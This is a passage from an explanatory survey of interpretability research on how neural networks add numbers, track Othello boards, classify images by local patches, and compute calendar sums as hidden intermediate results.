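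They divide the rest of the process into three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, the nine values of the sum's helix reproduced the effect of the real activity better than a 27-value statistical summary did. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the problems, and these neurons respond in waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced each neuron's input with a formula made of such waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance those neurons support.

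A model would use circles rather than add sizes along a line because its representation of size is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99. The fit was very good, with an R² of 0.997, yet adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent right. A small error on the line changes the answer by a unit or two. The circle of period 2 puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides, so a small error there doesn't confuse them.

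The account has a gap at its centre. Kantamneni and Tegmark can show the helices of a and b going in and the helix of a + b coming out, but they could not isolate the trigonometric step between them. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. Other methods could fill the gap. One is the Pizza method, which Zhong and colleagues found in some small networks in 2023. It takes the average of the two points on the circle:

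½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the average depends on a + b, but its length depends on a − b, so later processing has to correct for the length. One network can contain both Clock and Pizza circuits.

The fit is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the sum's helix has less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method, and they note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look unlike any in GPT-J. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between models. The best evidence for the Clock method in language models comes from GPT-J, while the best evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama3.1-8B, which fits the Clock method worst.

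Periodic patterns alone would prove little. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, whose peak at period 10 was larger than a transformer's. A linear probe recovered last digits well from the transformer's number codes but no better than chance from the LSTM's. A peak shows that the average code differs between last digits, but the codes for numbers that share a last digit can be so spread out that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues, among others, inferred too much from such peaks. However, both the small-network study and the GPT-J study also rely on interventions, and this criticism doesn't apply to those.

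### Working with remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem explains why a few circles can be enough. It applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. If you know a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13, you know its remainder on division by 91.

We can compute (58 + 43) mod 91 from remainders on division by 7 and 13. On division by 7, the two numbers leave 2 and 1, so their sum leaves 3. On division by 13, they leave 6 and 4, so their sum leaves 10. Neither calculation uses the other's result, so nothing is carried between them. The numbers below 91 that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88, and only 10 also leaves 3 on division by 7. The answer is therefore 10, which matches direct addition, since 58 + 43 = 101 and 101 − 91 = 10.

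Last digits work in the same way, because 10 = 2 × 5. In 36 + 59, one number is even and the other is odd, so the sum is odd. The numbers leave remainders of 1 and 4 when divided by 5, so the sum is divisible by 5. The only odd digit divisible by 5 is 5, so the sum ends in 5. The circles of period 2 and 5 are therefore enough to determine the last digit, and the circle of period 10 is a useful duplicate.

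Since 113 is prime, the theorem can't split it up, and the circles in the small network don't correspond to exact remainders. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks still use an approximate version of the theorem. A wave that repeats 14 times over 113 numbers repeats about every 8.07 numbers. A neuron tuned to this wave that responds most strongly to 50 also responds strongly to 42 and 58, slightly less to 34 and 66, and so on. These are nearly the numbers that share a remainder on division by 8, and they call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different set, and with enough frequencies, only the right answer is a strong member of every set.

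They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. If the modulus is n and a network adds up m equally weighted cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 113, a probability of 90 per cent and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, one more than the small network used. For a modulus 100 times as large, nine would be enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed the same trend.

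McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including the kinds of transformers that produce Clock and Pizza circuits. In the MLP-only networks, they could replace every neuron with a formula made of simple waves and keep accuracy at 100 per cent, though neurons in the deeper transformers needed more complicated formulas. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. The researchers conclude that Clock and Pizza are two ways of implementing one abstract algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

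Their theorems assume that neurons follow waves, and they studied only modular addition, so the result doesn't automatically apply to Llama3-8B. But it does make the two readings easier to reconcile. A neuron that responds to an approximate coset favours every answer in a set of possible answers, as a heuristic does. Together, the neurons count as an algorithm because a few frequencies generate all the sets, and a proof shows that they will usually single out the right answer.

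### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two companion papers from Anthropic, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum. Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained an auxiliary network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at any one token. They traced which active features influenced which others, then altered groups of features in the original model to check whether the effects were as expected.

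On 36 + 59, the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit along separate paths:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 59 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describing the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The candidates that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 92 is 7 away from the first, 3 from the second and 13 from the third, so the two results together point to 95. (The full account also includes a path of intermediate precision, which the table leaves out.)

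The estimate doesn't have to be right, but it has to fall within 5 of the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the right one is the nearest to the estimate only if the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 99 would still give 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is only 4 away, while 95 is 6 away. In general, if the true sum is S and the estimate is S + e, choosing the nearest number with the right last digit gives

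answer = S + 10 × (e/10, rounded to the nearest whole number)

If the estimate is off by exactly 5, two answers tie. If it is off by more than 5, the last digit is still right but the answer is wrong by 10, or by 20 if the estimate is off by more than 15. This description is idealised, because a real model adds graded contributions to the logits and doesn't measure distances.

GPT-J makes mistakes of this kind. When it gets a sum wrong and answers with a number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether forgotten carries could explain the answers that were 10 too low. If so, these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They trace the errors to the final stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above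 and below the right answer also get high logits.

If there is no carried digit, the information it would have supplied must come from somewhere else. Knowing only that the numbers are in the thirties and the fifties puts the sum between 80 and 98, which leaves both 85 and 95 possible. The school method decides between them by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a finer estimate of size instead. If it knows each number to within less than 2.5, its estimate of the sum will be within 5. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1.)

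The middle row of the table is needed because no feature in a single layer can detect "the sum is 5" for every pair of numbers. Such a feature adds separate effects from the two numbers and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose it fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four effects, so their two totals have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of them must therefore also reach the threshold, and the feature would fire for a pair that doesn't make 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row "lookup table" features, because each stores an entry such as "6 and 9 give 5". The model has memorised a small table of single-digit sums, as many people have, but those sums supply only part of the answer.

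The interventions mostly support this description. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disabled the last-digit path and left the estimate of size largely intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the feature for "6 and 9" spread the answers over a range of about 5. This suggests that, for this sum at least, the estimate of size was precise enough that only one number in its range had the right last digit.

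The same feature is active outside written sums. In one academic citation, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active there, and when they replaced it with the "9 and 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. So the mechanism isn't a collection of responses to familiar sums.

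The 36 + 59 study is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The auxiliary network is imperfect, and the researchers grouped and labelled its features by hand. The study shows how the model can add, but the model may not add every pair of numbers this way.

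### Two descriptions of one mechanism?

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". But they also call its features essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, in which separate calculations reinforce one another at the end. These statements are compatible if the heuristics are parts of one overall method.

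The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. Nikankin and colleagues worked up from the parts, while Kantamneni and Tegmark worked down from a method. In GPT-J, both approaches can describe the same neuron. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 responds to sums with certain last digits and often raises the logits of answers with the same period. Someone who plotted its activity on a grid, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would label it a remainder heuristic.

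Whether a mechanism looks orderly can also depend on the mathematics used to analyse it. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need nearly all frequencies, and concluded that the networks used a messier method for multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to analysing multiplication with tools designed for addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5, and multiplying them amounts to adding their exponents. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the network turned out to use only a few frequencies and a version of the Clock method. A bag of apparently unrelated rules in a language model could conceal a short method in the same way, but researchers would have to find that method to show this.

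Two accounts can still conflict if they concern the same level. The Clock method requires a representation of the sum that later layers read, whereas rules that each vote directly on the answer don't. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can settle such conflicts. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A system can compute this by checking for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested algorithms by swapping internal states and checking whether the output changed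 as predicted, and two different algorithms passed without error.

Language models have the same problem at the level of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each of a set of questions, such as one whose answer is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Patching all 12 often changed the answer, in this case from Paris to France. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group made the model favour the new answer, patching either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to do the same. These weren't arithmetic questions, but the result makes it risky to call a particular group of neurons *the* mechanism. The neurons' effects were also mostly additive, as one would expect of a bag of heuristics, although additive effects within one group don't rule out an orderly method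 in the network as a whole.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons whose removal cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, although replacing their activity with activity from other questions changed almost nothing. The model needed a signal from them, but the signal was nearly the same for every question. An ablation can therefore make neurons seem to carry information about the question when they don't. The comparison with non-matching neurons largely protects Nikankin and colleagues' main result from this error.

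If interventions can't single out one explanation, the choice has to depend partly on what distinguishes an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. An algorithm should give the exact answer when each step works as intended. A model using one can still make occasional mistakes, as people do in column addition. The remainder-and-size method meets this requirement as long as the estimate is close enough, and GPT-J's errors of 10 are the kind that a slip in such a method would produce. Llama3-8B's errors are less informative, since either a faulty algorithm or a bag of poorly calibrated rules could produce them.

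An algorithm should also work for all the inputs it is meant to handle. The small network's method covers all 12,769 pairs. The helix is less general. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so Kantamneni and Tegmark kept to numbers below that. The helix also explained less than a general statistical summary for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, uses substantially different methods for closely related kinds of two-number arithmetic. This fits a collection of local methods better than a single algorithm.

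The hardest requirement to meet is a short general description. The five cosines provide one for the small network, and the helix provides a partial one for GPT-J. But Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that favour answers beginning with 9 or 95, and one that favours "simple" numbers such as multiples of 100, and a description in terms of circles doesn't cover these. Some of the important neurons in Llama3-8B follow no recognisable rule. The more of these exceptions a description has to cover separately, the more it resembles a list of heuristics.

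The small networks satisfy all three requirements, so their heuristics do add up to an algorithm. Language models seem to calculate mainly from remainders and rough size, using many overlapping heuristics, but this description doesn't yet account for everything those heuristics do. A formula that predicted a language model's answers to new sums, including its wrong ones, would make the case for an algorithm much stronger.

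## Are board games and images handled in the same way?

In an arithmetic problem, a network receives both numbers and only has to combine them. In Othello, a network that receives only a list of moves has to work out the board position, which determines which moves are legal. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show who owns them.

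In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that start occupied, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

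### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probe, a small neural network, was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also edited the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. With the edits, there were an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without them. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average with the edits was 0.06. I find it hard to see how training could have supplied ready-made responses to those boards.

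Li and colleagues found that linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this to labelling discs by colour. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so its code for a black disc reverses with every turn. With the labels changed to match, linear probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Editing also became simple, because adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method.

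Later work has supported the main finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed colour. It concluded that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when discs are coded as "mine" or "yours". *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes can still read the board in networks trained on several variants of the game at once, though less accurately than in networks trained on a single variant.

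### How a local rule updates the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because a game may last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. When it processes move 21, its early layers have to work from partial results, because the finished board for move 20 exists only in later layers.

In a 2024 analysis, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager proposed that the network does this with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of them:

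If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are not empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Letters label the rows here, so the four squares run down a column from the edge of the board. If the new disc on A4 trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, all three now belong to the player who has just moved, and the next player would call them "yours". But the rule can be wrong if the new disc trapped a line in another direction.

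Neuron 421 in layer 1 (the layers run from 0 to 7) carries out the update. A neuron in layer 0 that detects a move to A4 helps it fire. Another neuron in layer 0 blocks it if B4 is empty, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier moves. In a sample of 50 games, neuron 421 failed to fire on a move to A4 in exactly the six games in which B4 or C4 was empty. In another seven, it fired even though at least one of the discs on B4 and C4 was "mine". Later layers had corrected the mistake by layer 4 in all seven games.

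In the example that led to its discovery, the rule accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change in the network's reading of C4. Lin and colleagues conjectured that many similar rules account for the rest. They also saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up fallible rules that offset one another's errors.

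### Matching neurons to legal moves

The evidence is broader for the next stage, where the network uses the board to find legal moves. Each line of discs that a move could trap counts as one pattern. A move in a corner can trap discs in three directions, and each line can be one to six discs long, which makes 18 patterns. Counting every square, direction and length gives 1,036 patterns.

Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation passes a threshold, and scored how well it picked out a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Their score was

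F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the neuron's firings that occur when a pattern is present, and R is the share of the patterns' appearances that make it fire. A neuron right 98 per cent of the time on both counts scores 0.98. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each served a single move covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns at that standard.

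The researchers then switched these neurons off in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this had a small but specific effect, lowering the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and raising that of other squares by 0.03 per cent. In layer 7, switching pattern neurons off raised the probability of the matching move by an average of 15 per cent, so those neurons normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suggest that this lowering evens out the predictions, since training on random games rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves.

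The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules, though their best guess was that there is none. The legal-move rules have a short description, since one sentence is enough to specify all 1,036 patterns. A programmer would write a loop over squares, directions and lengths, and the processor would make much the same local checks one after another. Nobody has found an equally short description of the rules that compute the board.

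Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

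They also took pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons matched to one of them. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of positions with the matching pattern and 7.9 per cent of those with the other. The rules therefore predict which neurons matter for which positions, but even with the matching pattern, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must contribute.

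How much of the network looks rule-like depends heavily on the standard used. Zhiyuan Zhang, in a thesis on Othello-GPT, studied features from auxiliary networks rather than individual neurons and required an F1 score above 0.99. With one type of auxiliary network, 58.1 per cent of features in layer 0 met that standard, but only 1.8 per cent did in layer 5. Zhang attributes the shortfall mainly to the vocabulary available for describing the features.

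### A test that failed

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, looked for rules that identify which discs change colour. Each rule specified a disc at the far end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Maar matched neurons to these rules, then fixed all the others at their average activity to see whether the matched ones could produce the flips alone. In the early layers, keeping the matched neurons active worked no better than fixing every neuron at its average. It worked better only in later layers, where a large number of neurons matched and so stayed active.

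Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and warns that the test covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The test is also harder than the ones above, because Maar checked whether a few neurons were enough by themselves, not just whether switching them off made a difference. The result concerns how the network computes the board, where Lin and colleagues had traced one rule in detail and conjectured the rest, so their evidence about legal moves is largely unaffected.

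Maar's other finding suggests that the rules leave out the role of attention heads. These seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those on which the disc changed colour. A simple model of this process agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8 per cent of colours. The network may therefore start with a rough estimate of the board, based mainly on recent moves, which its neurons then correct.

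*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the original experiments to seven language models and found that they learned similar representations of the board. The internal board is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of one network. The finding doesn't help decide whether the models compute the board with rules or a compact algorithm, since either could produce the same board.

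### A bag inside a composed computation

Othello-GPT is a case of composed computation because its early layers compute the board as an intermediate state, its later layers read it, and editing it changes the moves. But the network seems to compute the board largely with a bag of heuristics, and another bag turns the board into moves, so the two descriptions apply to different levels of the same network. A faulty rule in the first stage can also cause errors that a faulty vote on the final answer wouldn't. If C4 is wrongly marked "yours" and no later rule corrects it, every pattern neuron that checks C4 receives the wrong information.

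The stages overlap, though. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

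The network's mistakes also look like those of rules that usually work. *How High Is 0.6?* reports legal predictions for 99.94 per cent of positions overall, but 98.67 per cent after a player has had to pass. The input doesn't mark passes. Many attention heads separate "mine" from "yours" by attending to every other move, and a pass would disrupt that alternation. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked beyond the network's top prediction and measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58.

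These results come mainly from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on a much smaller set of championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that such a network may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board, which a network with a reliable internal board would not do.

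### Images as bags of patches

Image-recognition researchers found a related problem by studying networks' mistakes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. In a medical example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

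These are shortcut features. Unlike a correct arithmetic rule about last digits, which holds for every sum it covers, a network's habit of recognising cows by the grass around them can fail when a cow stands on a beach. Texture is a less obvious case because it belongs to the object, but networks of that period relied on it so heavily that they labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

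Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network, BagNet, that can't use the overall arrangement of an image at all. It examines small patches separately and averages their evidence for each class c:

ℓ_c = (1/N) Σᵢ w_c · f(xᵢ)

Here ℓ_c is the logit, N is the number of patches, f(xᵢ) is the 2,048 features computed from patch i alone, and w_c are the weights for the class. Computing the features takes many layers, so BagNet is a strict bag only in how it combines patches. With patches 33 pixels wide, its top five labels still included the right one for 87.6 per cent of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

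Some of the evidence BagNet used was odd. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it. Since BagNet only adds up evidence, five loose wheels should get a higher score for "bicycle" than a complete bicycle does.

Brendel and Bethge used this property to test ordinary networks. If δᵢ are changes to well-separated parts of an image x, a strict bag satisfies

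ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢδᵢ) = Σᵢ[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

If a network treats an image as a bag of parts, hiding several parts together reduces the evidence by the sum of the reductions from hiding each part separately. VGG-16, a widely used network at the time, came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, so even then the bag described some networks better than others.

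Many current vision models depend much more on arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it recognised both images. BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, close to chance. Two transformers with the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy scored very differently. One trained on labelled images scored 23.6 per cent, while SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, scored 77.8 per cent. Training evidently matters a great deal here, and ImageNet accuracy does not reveal the difference.

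DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1 per cent. When Doshi and colleagues let its patches exchange information only with their near neighbours, its score fell sharply, most of all when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking exchange with the near neighbours instead made little difference. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found a matching contrast inside the models. DINOv2 preserves the two-dimensional layout of the patches through all its layers, while a transformer trained on labels squeezes it almost into a line by layer 5.

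*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 models by training linear probes to separate objects from their backgrounds, then filling both with random textures. For several models the probes worked as well as before, so the information they read must depend on shape. Most models trained to recognise labelled objects did worse. The test doesn't show whether the models use that information to identify objects.

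## Do networks also compute intermediate results and use them?

Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and then uses it to find legal moves, but it is a small network that has learned only one game. A large language model could answer many two-step questions without taking either step, because the question and its answer often appear together in the training text. The most detailed evidence that a language model takes both steps comes from calendar questions.

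In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model had to answer without writing out any working. They also asked about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and gave the model plain additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

Earlier work gave Feucht and colleagues reason to expect a one-step method. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, and the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers by rotating such points. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B could in principle go halfway round the circle to February without using a number. But Feucht and colleagues found that it adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and then converts 14 into February. The 14 is an intermediate result that never appears in the output.

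The model's mistakes fit this account. It answers every question correctly when the count stays within the calendar year, as in "three months after June". When the count runs past December, accuracy drops to 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for sums from 25 to 36. If the model rotated round a circle of months, passing December should lower its accuracy no more than passing June, because a circle has no first month.

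### Locating the sum

Ordinary activation patching replaces everything at a position, which is too coarse to separate the starting month from the number of months to add. Feucht and colleagues used a finer method, distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. It then replaces the activity along those directions only:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

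Here h_o is the stream in the original run, h_c is the stream in a run on another question, and the columns of R are the directions. Suppose the original question is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". If the directions carry the starting month, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts R to make such predictions come true as often as possible, and the researchers then test R on pairs of questions that the search didn't use.

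For calculations with months, eight directions were enough, out of 4,096 dimensions in the stream. The number of months to add reaches the last token position at layer 15, and the starting month seems to arrive in the attention part of layer 18. When the researchers swapped the starting month just before that layer's MLP, the swap succeeded in 93 per cent of tests. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could now swap the result of the calculation. The MLP in layer 18 must therefore do much of the combining of the two inputs. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain addition pointed to the same layer.

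At this stage the result isn't yet on a circle of months. The researchers couldn't reliably find such a circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

### Moving the sum between problems

None of this shows whether layer 18 produces 14 or February, since swapping either would change the answer in the same way. To find out, Feucht and colleagues patched the result from one kind of problem into another.

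Researchers first took the result of "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months. The model answered February, whatever the original question was. For months, such insertions worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly by itself. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers then did the reverse. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, the model answered 14. Such patches produced the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that calendar sums are too small for the model to need a hundreds digit, so the patch doesn't specify one. The patches never made the model more likely to answer with a month. They also preserved the difference between 9 and 21, although both lead to September, so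 the inserted state could not have represented only the final answer.

I find these transfers more convincing than the results within each task. The search chose its directions to make swaps between month questions work, so their success is partly due to the fitting. But the fitting did not require a result from one task to make sense in the other.

The strongest evidence comes from questions the model gets wrong. To find the month that is twenty months after October, the model can first compute 10 + 20 = 30 and then convert 30 to June. When the researchers patched intermediate results from incorrectly answered questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. This suggests that it had often computed the sum correctly but failed to convert it to the right month. If the model had relied on a direct association between the question and a month,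 there would be no reason to expect a correct sum when the answer was wrong.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in layer 18 whose fixed vectors point largely along the directions that carry the sum. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. The neurons that met the same standard for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, with one exception. The researchers tested them by setting their activity to zero, and then by setting the activity of every other neuron in the layer to zero instead:

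| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The calendar figures are for questions that add no more than one full cycle, such as 12 months. The 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes, but all the other layers stayed intact, so these neurons can't do addition alone. The researchers set the selection cut-off by eye and probably missed a few neurons. Most of the fall from 95 to 86 per cent comes from additions in which both numbers are large.

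The neurons fall into six groups, which fire at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. No group has the period of 7, 12 or 24 that one would expect if the model were working directly with weeks, years or days. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the groups with periods 2, 5 and 10 have to produce remainders of 0, 2 and 2.

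The neurons in a group produce the remainder together. Each one contributes an arrow on the group's circle, with a fixed direction and a length that depends on how strongly the neuron fires, and the sum of the arrows points roughly to the right position. A bag of heuristics combines contributions in the same way, except that they favour an answer instead of a position on a circle. The group with period 2 has two neurons, which favour odd and even sums. When the researchers switched both off, some of the probability moved from the right month to the neighbouring months.

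Nikankin and colleagues would probably label many of these neurons remainder heuristics. Feucht and colleagues add evidence about where the heuristics' combined output goes next.

### How a gated neuron multiplies

The neurons in Llama models are gated, which means that each takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. If g and u are the weights for the two readings, the neuron's activation is

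a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

In the questions about hours, neuron 8887 uses two readings, one for each input. The first responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Both respond to "six hours after 15:00", where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Suppose each reading is 3 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Their product is then 9 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the neuron added the readings instead, it would get 6 when both conditions held and 3, half as much, when only one did.

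By the researchers' measure, 17 of the 28 neurons show this division in the questions about hours. The other 11 use both readings for both inputs, as all 28 do in plain addition.

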